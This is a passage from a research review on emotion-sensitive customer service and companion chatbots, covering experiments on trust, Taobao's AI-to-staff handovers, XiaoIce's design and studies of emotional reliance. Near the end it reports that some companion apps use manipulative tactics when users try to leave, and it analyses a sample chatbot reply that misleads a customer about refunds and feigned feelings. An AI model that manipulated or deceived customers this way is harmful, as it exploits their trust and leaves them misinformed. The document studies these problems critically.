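A small pilot study found the opposite. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an imaginary computer problem and a mood to go with it, such as the mood of someone who had had a rough day at work. Fourteen chatted with a version of ChatGPT-3.5 that adapted its tone. A sentiment tool scored each message, and the score determined which of three instructions the model received. The other 16 chatted with a version told to remain stoic and focus on the problem.

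| Measure | Adapts to emotion | Stoic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.13 |
| Belief that it has the necessary knowledge (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 3.44 |
| Willingness to use it again (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 3.31 |

Overall, 67% of people said they had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the two versions. Negative emotions fell by similar amounts in both groups, from an average of 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale. People still trusted the adaptive chatbot more and thought it knew more. Brun and colleagues warn that emotional replies could lead people to trust a chatbot too much.

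This is much weaker evidence than the three experiments in *Bots with Empathy*. The participants were friends and family of the researchers, who ran the study as a class project, and the moods were imaginary. The stoic chatbot may also have seemed colder than an ordinary service chatbot, which would exaggerate the benefit of adapting to emotion.

Still, both results could be correct. A reply such as "I can see that you're angry" shows customers that the software is inferring their mood, whereas a warmer tone may not. A company could test this by comparing a chatbot that names the customer's emotion with one that is just friendly and quick to help.

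### Why anger and sadness need different replies

Many companies give their chatbots a name, a face and a personality. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found in *Blame the Bot* (2022) that this can backfire with angry customers. They asked 201 people, recruited online, to imagine that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. In the angry version of the story, delivery had also been late and customer service had passed them from one representative to another.

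Half of the participants then chatted with a chatbot called "the Automated Customer Service Center" and half with one called "Jamie", which had a face and referred to itself as "I". Both followed the same script, which ended with a promise that a representative would get in touch. A separate study repeated the experiment with a sad version of the story. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

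| Customer's mood | Automated center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Jamie made angry customers less satisfied and sad ones more satisfied, and both differences are statistically significant. The difference for neutral customers could be due to chance. This is a good argument for detecting specific emotions, because a company that used only a sentiment score to decide when to show Jamie would please some customers and annoy others.

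Crolic and colleagues think the problem is that people expect more from a humanlike chatbot. In another experiment, participants rated how much they expected the chatbot to do for them before the chat, averaging 5.50 out of 7 for Jamie and 4.94 for the automated center. Their ratings after the chat were similar, at 3.88 and 4.09, so Jamie had disappointed them more. Angry and neutral customers were similarly disappointed, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy from the company. The researchers argue that angry people are quicker to blame and punish others. This part of the explanation is less certain, because the test of whether raised expectations affected angry customers more than neutral ones was not statistically significant.

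Two other results suggest ways to avoid the problem. When the chatbot fully answered the customer's questions, angry participants thought equally well of the company whether or not the chatbot was humanlike. Warning people beforehand that it was "just a bot" and not to get their hopes too high removed the difference in expectations. A company can put such a warning in the chatbot's greeting without having to detect emotion.

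The researchers also analysed 461,689 real chats from a European telecom company whose chatbot had a name and a cartoon face. They used the number of times customers typed the chatbot's name as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Among customers who used angry words, those who typed the name more often were less satisfied. There was no such link among customers who used no angry words. This fits the experiments, but only 7.5% of chats had a rating. Customers also weren't assigned to use the name, so angry customers may have repeated it because the chat was already going badly.

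None of these experiments tested comforting replies. A sentence of sympathy is different from a name and a face, but either may make people expect humanlike help. A chatbot that apologises warmly and then pastes in the refund rules could disappoint an angry customer for the same reason Jamie did.

### What customers wrote after an apology or an explanation

Researchers can use EmoWOZ-CS to compare sympathy with practical help because its operators labelled each of their messages with the strategies it used, such as apology, empathy or explanation. Labat and colleagues then counted the emotions that annotators had found in the customer's next turn.

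After an explanation, 34.5% of the emotion labels were gratitude and 36.8% were neutral. After an expression of empathy, 11.3% were gratitude and 60.6% were neutral. After an apology, 23.5% were gratitude. Telling customers where else they could get help was followed by gratitude more often than by a neutral reply, perhaps partly because it tended to come at the end of a chat, when people say thanks anyway.

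Anger and annoyance together made up about 11% of the labels after an apology and 10% after empathy, compared with about 14% across all the customer turns that Labat and colleagues used in their forecasting tests. They therefore overstate anger and annoyance when they conclude that apologies and empathy often leave customers wanting something, angry or annoyed. Anger was much more common after clearly bad service, and alone made up 24.2% of the labels after an inappropriate reply. Sympathy seems to have produced a weak response more often than a bad one.

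The operators also chose when to use each strategy, so these figures don't show each strategy's effect. People apologise when something has gone wrong, and are more likely to give a full explanation when they have an answer. The team grouped consecutive messages into one turn, so an apology could appear in the same turn as a refusal. If a customer reacts angrily to "I'm so sorry, but I can't refund that", the refusal is the more likely cause. Some chats were also steered towards a bad ending, which may have distorted the figures further.

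Even so, the results fit the experiments in *Blame the Bot*, in which a humanlike chatbot did no harm when the customer's problem was solved. Telling the customer with the missing refund when it will arrive and why it is late would probably help more than a second apology.

### Larger trials of AI in customer service

Some recent field experiments are far larger than these laboratory studies, but they test AI that helps human staff. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Taobao that gave randomly chosen staff an LLM-based assistant. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested solutions, which staff could use, change or ignore. Customers served by these staff gave higher ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

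The assistant raised ratings for staff who had previously received low ratings and lowered them for the top fifth, whose customers also came back more often. Ni and colleagues found that these top performers spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly when they used the assistant.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* discusses another randomised experiment with chat staff, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas. Ni and colleagues report that the AI's suggestions in that experiment made staff messages more empathetic, informative and focused on solutions, and that customer sentiment improved. Since all three changed together, we can't credit the improvement to empathy alone. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of help worked poorly when customers needed the company to fix an earlier failure, which is when they are most likely to be upset.

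The two trials show that ratings can improve without any change in how many problems the company solves, so AliMe's higher satisfaction scores don't prove that more customers got their refunds or parcels. Neither trial randomly switched comforting replies on and off in a live service chatbot.

### How Taobao hands a chat to staff

If the chatbot can't solve the problem, a member of staff may be able to. In one example from Wang and colleagues' paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI apologised, checked the order and said there was no problem with the refund. The customer kept asking where the rest of the money was. A member of staff then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

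Taobao's AI system has one monitor that triggers emotional escalations and another that triggers technical escalations. The technical monitor checks for requests the AI can't handle, including cases where the customer changes the subject. Staff can also take over a chat on their own initiative.

The experiment covered 680,676 chats between 15 and 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI on suitable chats while handling the rest themselves, and 345 to handle all their chats without it. Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed from the two weeks before the experiment. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of changes that affected everyone, such as a busy week. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence than AliMe's before-and-after comparison.

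In chats eligible for the AI, ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, and the chats were about 15% shorter. The rate at which customers came back about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an analysis by the hour.

Ratings rose slightly, by 0.091 points, in the chats that workers supervising the AI handled themselves. The workers switched away from these chats less often, probably because the AI was doing part of their work. Across all chats, the change in ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, so a company that looked only at the overall average could easily miss the fall among customers who dealt with the AI.

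### Results for each kind of handover

Wang and colleagues then divided the AI's chats into four groups and matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches, with changes in length converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works for small changes but leads them to report a 48% reduction as 64.6%.

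| What happened | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Staff took over unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

Technical escalation worked fairly well. Chats took longer, but customers rated them about the same as chats with staff and were no more likely to make contact again. Emotional escalation had the worst results on every measure in the table. When staff stepped in unprompted, ratings fell by less, and there is weak evidence that repeat contacts also fell.

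The ratings for emotional escalation come from only 446 rated chats, counting both the AI chats and their matches. The fall in ratings is plausibly between about 0.6 and 1.3 points. That range overlaps with the ranges for unprompted takeovers and for chats with no escalation, so it is uncertain how the three groups rank by size of fall.

Customers whose chats were not escalated gave much lower ratings, by 0.858 points, than customers who dealt with staff, even though the AI finished these chats without help and the customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked the AI's way of communicating. The monitor may also have missed some frustrated customers. The paper's description of the monitor gives no precision or recall, so the number missed is unknown.

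This group is also much larger than the emotional one. Weighting the four changes in rating by the number of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the main analysis. About two thirds of that average comes from chats with no escalation and less than a fifth from emotional escalations, so even a perfect emotional handover would have left most of the fall in ratings.

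### Why the handover may come too late

Wang and colleagues first suggest that emotional escalation had poor results because the monitor reacted too late. They used an LLM to score the customer's negative sentiment in each round of the chats. Emotional escalations tended to happen near the end of a chat, after frustration had built up. Technical escalations and unprompted takeovers happened much earlier, when customers were only moderately negative.

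Message counts show the same pattern. Staff handled 43% of the exchanges in chats with an emotional escalation, compared with 65% in those with a technical escalation and 60% in those where staff took over unprompted. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that customers had about seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one.

A lower threshold would catch frustration earlier, but workers on Taobao handled about three chats at once, so each extra false alarm would take their attention away from another customer. Predicting the customer's next emotion might help, but the predictions tested on EmoWOZ-CS were not accurate enough to rely on.

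A company could also have some staff only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But they would spend their shifts with customers already unhappy with the AI, which could be exhausting, and they might lose touch with ordinary service work. The company would also lose the small improvement in the chats that supervisors now handle themselves.

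### Why staff may do less after an emotional handover

The second explanation is that staff put less effort into these chats. An LLM scored what staff wrote after taking over, and its scores agreed well with those of two research assistants on a sample of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
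| Messages from staff | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Workers who took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers showed about as much empathy after an emotional escalation as after other kinds, but they did less to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues connect this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts make no difference. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer after seven failed exchanges may assume that nothing they do will help.

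Other explanations are less psychological. By the time of an emotional escalation, the AI may have asked most of the useful questions and tried the standard solutions, leaving the worker with less to ask or offer. Some customers may have stopped replying. Workers also had little financial reason to persist, because Alibaba paid them for the number of eligible chats and applied its quality bonus only to other chats. This pay rule applied to all three kinds of takeover, so it can't explain the differences in the table by itself, but it may have made it easier for workers to give up on the hardest chats.

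Most of the differences are also modest. Staff sent about 10% fewer messages and replied only a second slower than after a technical escalation. The drop in initiative is larger and might matter more to customers, but the experiment can't show how much this drop contributed to the fall in ratings.

### How much of the gap comes from selection

Alibaba assigned workers to the AI at random, but which customers became frustrated was not random, so the comparison between the four groups relies on matching. For each AI chat, Wang and colleagues looked for a staff-only chat with a similar customer, worker and type of problem, and a first customer message similar in mood and urgency.

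This can't fully account for what happened later. Customers in the emotional group began almost calm, with an average negative sentiment of 1.73 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe), and their matches began at 1.67. But every customer in the emotional group later showed frustration or doubt, while only some of the matched customers became frustrated.

This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose one chat in ten goes badly no matter who handles it, and customers rate those chats 2 and all the others 4. The monitor picks out the AI chats that go badly, which average 2. Their matches are an ordinary mixture of good and bad chats, which averages 3.8. The AI chats appear 1.8 points worse, even though the AI did no harm.

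By contrast, selection makes chats with no escalation look better. In the same example, their ratings would average 4, slightly higher than those of their matches. In the real experiment, they were rated 0.858 points lower than their matches, even though the monitors had removed many of the chats that were going wrong. The AI's true effect on these customers may therefore be even worse than the table shows.

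The overall fall of 0.412 points doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing all eligible chats between randomly assigned groups of workers. It shows that the AI system lowered ratings. It is unknown how much of the 0.928-point fall after emotional escalations comes from the AI, from late or half-hearted help by staff, or from the selection of frustrated customers. The causes of the 6-point rise in repeat contacts are uncertain for the same reason. These explanations can also overlap, since the AI's mistakes probably frustrated some customers.

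Wang and colleagues could narrow this down by running the frustration monitor on the chats that staff handled alone, then comparing customers who became frustrated with the AI to those who became equally frustrated with a person. That would remove much of the selection bias, but it still wouldn't show whether the handover helped, because every chat the monitor flagged went to staff. To test that, Taobao could pass a random half of customers to staff at the first sign of frustration and leave the other half with the AI until the monitor's usual trigger. If the customers passed on early came back less often about the same refund, the earlier handover would be worth the extra staff time.

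## Why people come to treat an emotionally responsive chatbot as a companion

A customer who asks Taobao about a missing refund usually wants the money and a short chat, but users of some other chatbots return every day to talk about themselves, and a few call the chatbot a friend or partner. Researchers have proposed that people apply social habits to computers and feel heard when a reply recognises their feelings, which leads them to confide more. Memory and repeated contact would then turn those confidences into something like a relationship.

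Most of the evidence for this chain comes from companion chatbots, which companies build or sell to meet social or emotional needs, and from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. This evidence applies to service chatbots only to the extent that they work the same way.

### Social habits with machines

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a simple script and often turned users' statements into questions, as some psychotherapists do. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. People can therefore respond socially to a program that, like ELIZA, cannot detect emotion. Pamungkas (2018), in *Emotionally-Aware Chatbots*, identifies Parry, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid person, as the first chatbot to involve emotion.

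Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford studied people's social reactions to computers in the 1990s. In one experiment by Nass's team, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, as if they were sparing its feelings. The team summed up its findings as "computers are social actors". Saavedra, Chocarro and colleagues apply the idea to service chatbots, whose users may also attribute human traits to them.

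There is good evidence that people are polite to chatbots, but this does little to explain why they come to treat one as a companion. People are polite to strangers too, and a customer who types "thanks so much!" to a refund chatbot may simply have good manners.

### Feeling heard and confiding

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) defines feeling heard as the sense that someone has received a message with attention, empathy and respect. The researchers varied how well a chatbot made people feel heard, to test whether this explains why companion chatbots reduce loneliness. Feeling heard seems to depend on who people think is replying. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI replies can make people feel heard, but less so when the replies are labelled as AI.

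Customers often know that a service chatbot is software, which may keep them from treating it as a companion even when it responds to their emotions. In *Bots with Empathy*, chatbots that acknowledged customers' negative emotions often irritated them instead of making them feel closer.

The best test of the later steps is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an LLM for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activations, they created five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal and emotional topics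 or UK policy, and gave only some of the models access to the person's earlier chats.

People who talked to the warm versions felt 10.3 points more understood on a 100-point scale than those who talked to the cold ones, but only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Comfort with sharing was already high in every group, averaging 68 points, so warmth could add little.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's warmth. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised comfort with sharing by 6.7 points, and the gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the last. People seem to get used to confiding in a chatbot by doing it, even if the chatbot is not especially warm. A comforting reply about a late parcel might therefore matter less than asking how the customer's week has been.

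### Repeated contact and memory

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion platform, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Early confiding did not clearly predict later use for companionship, so the study offers no clear evidence that confiding leads to companionship. How much the chatbot was already part of someone's daily life was a better predictor, and it also predicted how much they confided a year later.

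This suggests a different order, in which people first get into the habit of using a chatbot and then confide in it. The survey can't prove that, since people who make a chatbot part of their day may differ in other ways from those who don't. All the respondents had also chosen to use a companion platform.

Kirk and colleagues' work also suggests that repeated contact matters. In their four-week trial, people who had talked to a warm model were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than those who had talked to a cold one. In a second trial, where 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, there was no clear difference.

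At the end of each trial, people could choose to spend time saying goodbye to the model. In the four-week trial, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. By a rough calculation, about 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye, many of them probably out of politeness. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so some of the gap could have other causes.

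Memory had surprisingly little effect, although people noticed it. They rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it could use their earlier chats and 33 when it couldn't. They also saw a model with memory as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. But memory had no effect on how engaging or helpful they found the model, or on most of the other outcomes. The warm models seemed more personalised even when they couldn't use people's earlier chats.

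Memory may do more to sustain an established relationship than to start one, so four weeks may be too short for it to matter. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of an online community for people with AI partners who said of the companion, "He has no memory left," after losing most of a chat history to a glitch.

### How Microsoft designed XiaoIce for companionship

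Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion meant to form long-term emotional connections with users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 660 million active users in five countries and follows one of them over about two months. He began by asking what XiaoIce could do, was discussing comics with it within two weeks, and talked to it almost every day after seven weeks. Two weeks later he told it that a woman had turned him down. The example shows the kind of relationship Microsoft wanted, but not how common it was.

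The first of three stages in XiaoIce's empathy module rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. If the user types "Never heard of that" about a song called "The Time Machine", the module replaces "that" with the title.

XiaoIce then builds a list that describes the user's side of the conversation. Classifiers fill in the topic, the purpose of the message (one of 11 kinds, such as a greeting or a request), the emotion (one of five) and the user's opinion of the topic. If XiaoIce can identify the user, the list also includes age, gender, interests, occupation and personality.

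In the last stage, the module makes a matching list for the reply. Hand-written rules usually keep the reply on the user's topic and make it positive. The list also includes details of XiaoIce's character, which in China is a sympathetic 18-year-old girl. XiaoIce then finds or writes possible replies and uses both lists to rank them.

The model that writes new replies is a GRU. It first combines the user's list *e*₁ with the reply's list *e*₂:

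*v* = σ(*W*₁*e*₁ + *W*₂*e*₂)

It then adds *v* to its input at every word, so the user's mood and XiaoIce's character can influence the whole sentence. AliMe's prepared replies did not depend on the customer's personality or interests.

The two systems were also built for different purposes. A company usually wants a refund chat to end in as few turns as possible, whereas Microsoft measured XiaoIce's success partly by the average number of turns in a conversation, and reported an average of 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a conversation in China that lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours.

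This difference affects how the software treats small signs of boredom. One of XiaoIce's cues to change the subject is a user typing "OK" or "I see". In a month-long test, this feature lengthened conversations by half a turn. In a service chat, "OK" often means the customer has what they need, so a chatbot that responded by recommending a song would be annoying.

Zhou and colleagues found no significant change in conversation length when they tested the empathy module, but the number of active users on Weibo, a Chinese social network, rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They credit the module, though the figures appear to compare two dates instead of two groups of users, so publicity or other new features could have contributed. If the module was responsible, it brought people back without making their conversations longer, and a service chatbot with short chats could in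 principle do the same.

Damani and colleagues had a similar aim for Microsoft's Ruuh. They wanted it to meet social needs, for example by sharing a user's happiness when their team won, and described emotion detection as a way to deepen engagement.

### How people use general-purpose assistants

Companies did not build ChatGPT or Claude mainly for companionship, so they are a better comparison for service chatbots than XiaoIce is. Emotional conversations make up a small share of their use. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as emotional, which included relationship advice, coaching and counselling. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In a later Anthropic count, described by the University of Michigan, people asked for personal advice, a different category, in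 about 6% of a million conversations.

The share of people who use AI for companionship or support is much larger than the share of conversations devoted to it. A third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of that third used general-purpose assistants.

A few users account for much of the emotional use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. They focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice feature and followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users for three months. Most signs appeared rarely or never in most of these users' conversations. Among the top tenth, the signs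 appeared regularly, and for a few people, in more than half of conversations.

Users did not generally become more emotional over time, though a small group did. The classifiers detected most signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, so this behaviour may be even rarer with text-based service chatbots.

Some people start using a chatbot for practical help and come to treat it as a companion. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, but didn't say how often. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found similar accounts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. They used an LLM to classify 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. In 10.2% of these posts, a relationship had begun unintentionally through practical use, while in 6.5%, the user had deliberately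 looked for a companion. ChatGPT appeared as the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika, a well-known companion app, in 1.6%.

The researchers' conclusion that AI companionship rarely begins intentionally is too strong, because the two figures together cover only about a sixth of the posts. Replika has its own Reddit community, so people who went looking for a companion may post there instead. The labels are also uncertain, because a second LLM agreed only moderately with the first. The posts show that practical use can lead to a relationship, but not how likely this is for an ordinary user, since someone who uses ChatGPT only to write emails has no reason to join the community studied.

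### Effects on loneliness and emotional reliance

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 they recruited completed the study. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

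On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could be due to something else, such as holidays. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. They also showed more emotional reliance (regular dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company), which the team measured by asking about distress at separation and feeling that they needed the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use as well as the other way round.

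Results for non-personal topics, the most relevant to service chats, are mixed. Shi and colleagues used the same trial to compare changes in whom people preferred to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Preference for AI | Preference for people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Open-ended | +9.5% | −5.4% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This suggests that practical conversations alone don't make people want to confide in AI. But Fang and colleagues found that emotional reliance rose more steeply with daily use in the non-personal group than in the open-ended one. Perhaps some people come to depend on a useful tool without wanting to discuss their problems with it. The researchers measured reliance by asking participants about needing the chatbot, and someone who relies on it for budgeting may also say they need it.

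Kirk and colleagues' trial gives clearer evidence about warmth, because they varied it at random. In weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended, people who talked to warm models scored 6 points higher than those who talked to cold ones. The warm models also put people in a slightly better mood straight after each conversation, but after four weeks warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression.

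The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. As the weeks passed, people felt less understood, especially by the warm models, yet they grew sadder about losing access. People became most attached to moderately warm models, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that moderate level.

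About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. Random variation in people's answers would produce this pattern in some of them anyway, so comparing warm and cold models is more useful. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

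Longer use of companion chatbots may go with lower well-being. In the Character.AI survey, people who were still heavily involved with the chatbot after a year reported slightly lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues found that this was mainly explained by spending less time with other people in person. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at once. Someone whose friends had moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to the chatbot. Also, almost two thirds of the original participants didn't complete the second survey.

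*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games, partly to test whether lonelier people would come to see the chatbot as more human. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a four-week follow-up in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Frequent use alone therefore does not show that someone relies on a chatbot emotionally.

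Many users of companion chatbots say they benefit. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, 25.4% described a clear overall benefit and 3.0% an overall harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% and better mental health in 6.2%, and some members credited a companion with saving their life. However, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence, 4.3% avoided real relationships and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. People who post in a supportive community are probably more satisfied than those who gave up on their companion, so these figures may overstate the benefits and understate the harms.

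### What happens with service chatbots

There is little direct evidence on companionship with service chatbots, but people do make small talk with chatbots built for practical tasks. In *All Work and No Play?*, Liao, Hussain and colleagues studied CHIP, a workplace chatbot that answered employees' questions. According to Whang's (2020) summary, employees also gave it feedback, asked about the system itself and chatted playfully, often in the same conversations as their work questions. Playfulness may be a way of testing what the software can do, and it is not a sign of attachment.

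By 2017, Alibaba's AliMe had an engine for small talk, so the company evidently expected it from shoppers. More recent research on shopping assistants has paid small talk little attention. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) sorts requests to a travel platform's assistant into attractions, hotels, travel planning, customer support, flights, other transport and "other", which is probably where a message about a lonely holiday would be counted.

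Companies have also tested friendly personas, but mostly to see whether they improve satisfaction or sales. The experiments in *Blame the Bot* and *Bots with Feelings* suggest that some customers welcome a more personal chatbot, but participants had only a single short chat about an imaginary problem.

*Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots* studied real transactions in which a US clothing retailer's chatbot bought used clothes from customers. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot up to three humanlike features: humour, delayed replies and social presence. These features made customers more likely to complete the sale, but also more sensitive to the price offered. The researchers suggest that customers began to judge the offer's fairness or to negotiate. This is evidence that customers responded to the chatbot socially, but not that they treated it as a companion,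 because people expect fairness from traders as well as from friends.

Lonely customers may choose a service robot because it spares them a conversation with a person, rather than because they want a companion. The University of Essex's *Why lonely people would prefer a robot over human interaction* (2025) describes a study in which 354 people saw a hotel check-in scenario and chose between a robot and an employee. Lonely people were more inclined to choose the robot. The researchers think loneliness can make people less confident about talking to others, so a robot feels less demanding. The result may not apply to text chatbots, since the study used an imagined hotel robot.

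None of these studies followed customers for weeks to see whether they became attached. They support the first step in the chain and give some reason to think that a friendly persona appeals to certain customers. They provide no good evidence that service chatbots cause emotional reliance or that they can't.

### How far the findings carry over

The findings may apply to service chatbots, because people often become attached to assistants that nobody designed as companions. However, a typical service chatbot lacks several of the conditions under which this happens.

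| Condition | Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants | Typical service chatbot | Newer LLM systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open topics | Almost any subject | Orders, refunds and faults, sometimes with small talk | Some allow casual conversation |
| Repeated contact | Often weekly or daily | Mostly when the customer has a problem | Could rise if the assistant also helps people shop |
| Memory | Often carries over between chats | Often limited to the current chat | Developers are building and testing it |
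| Long conversations | Common on companion chatbots | Usually short | No clear sign of a change |

Repeated contact is probably the most important difference between Kirk and colleagues' main trial and customer service. Participants in that trial talked to the model for 100 to 200 minutes over a month. A customer with a late refund might spend ten minutes with a chatbot and not return until the next problem. That is much closer to the trial in which people had a single conversation, which had no clear effect on their interest in AI companionship or their emotional health a month later.

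The topic of conversation matters almost as much. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, talking about personal issues changed people's preferences, while non-personal conversations hardly did. A conversation about a refund can become personal, for example when a customer explains that the money was for a funeral. But the company has no reason to have its chatbot ask about the family the next day, and the customer probably wouldn't want that.

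Companies also have less incentive to encourage attachment when they use a chatbot mainly for support, because every extra turn in a refund chat costs them money. Companion apps, by contrast, benefit when people stay, and some use manipulative tactics when users try to leave.

Newer LLM systems are beginning to provide some of the missing conditions. *HiMeS* (2026), a design for personalised assistants, instructs its model to draw on the user's chat history, adjust its tone to the user's emotions and talk casually about casual topics. But it also limits replies to 150 characters, which makes long personal conversations unlikely. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025), which tests long-term memory in e-commerce assistants, instructs the model to reuse an earlier answer when someone repeats a question. This saves time but doesn't involve knowing anything about the person's life.

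Adding memory to a service chatbot may therefore change less than expected, particularly since memory mostly had no effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A bigger change would be a shopping assistant that asks friendly questions and that people open every evening for ideas about dinner or clothes. Its conversations would be frequent and open-ended, and the company would profit from longer visits. Studies of general-purpose assistants would then be a reasonable guide to its effects, even if the company called it customer service.

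A company can watch for emotional reliance without inferring anyone's emotions, by counting the customers who return often without an order, a fault or a product to ask about. If there are almost none, emotional reliance is unlikely to be a common problem. If there is a small group, the company should look at what its chatbot says to them, because in the ChatGPT data a few people accounted for much of the emotional use while the average user showed very little.

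## When a sympathetic reply misleads the customer

Suppose the customer whose refund is 18 days late adds, "I assume I'll get the delivery fee back too." The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry about the wait. I understand how frustrating this is, and we're looking into it. And yes, you'll get the delivery fee back too." The customer may now believe four things that could all be false: that a person is replying, that the writer feels sorry, that the company has understood the problem and will act, and that the company refunds delivery fees.

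Sympathetic replies can mislead in different ways. In *Robot Betrayal*, a work on robot ethics, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents the world outside itself, for example by giving a false weather report. In superficial state deception, it appears to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

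| What the customer believes | Words that encourage it | Kind of deception, if it is one |
|---|---|---|
| A person is replying | "I" | Superficial state |
| The writer feels sorry | "I'm so sorry" | Superficial state |
| The company will act | "we're looking into it" | External state |
| The facts are right | "you'll get the delivery fee back" | External state |

The sample reply may also involve hidden state deception if the customer doesn't know that software is scoring their mood.

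Danaher's definition of deception covers speech as well as appearance, though he writes about robots with bodies. A signal is deceptive if it breaks the expectations people normally have of such signals and this serves some further purpose. The purpose can belong to the robot or to someone behind it, who with a service chatbot is nearly always the company. An LLM that gets the delivery rules wrong by accident therefore doesn't deceive anyone in Danaher's sense, though the customer is just as badly informed.

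### Believing that a person is replying

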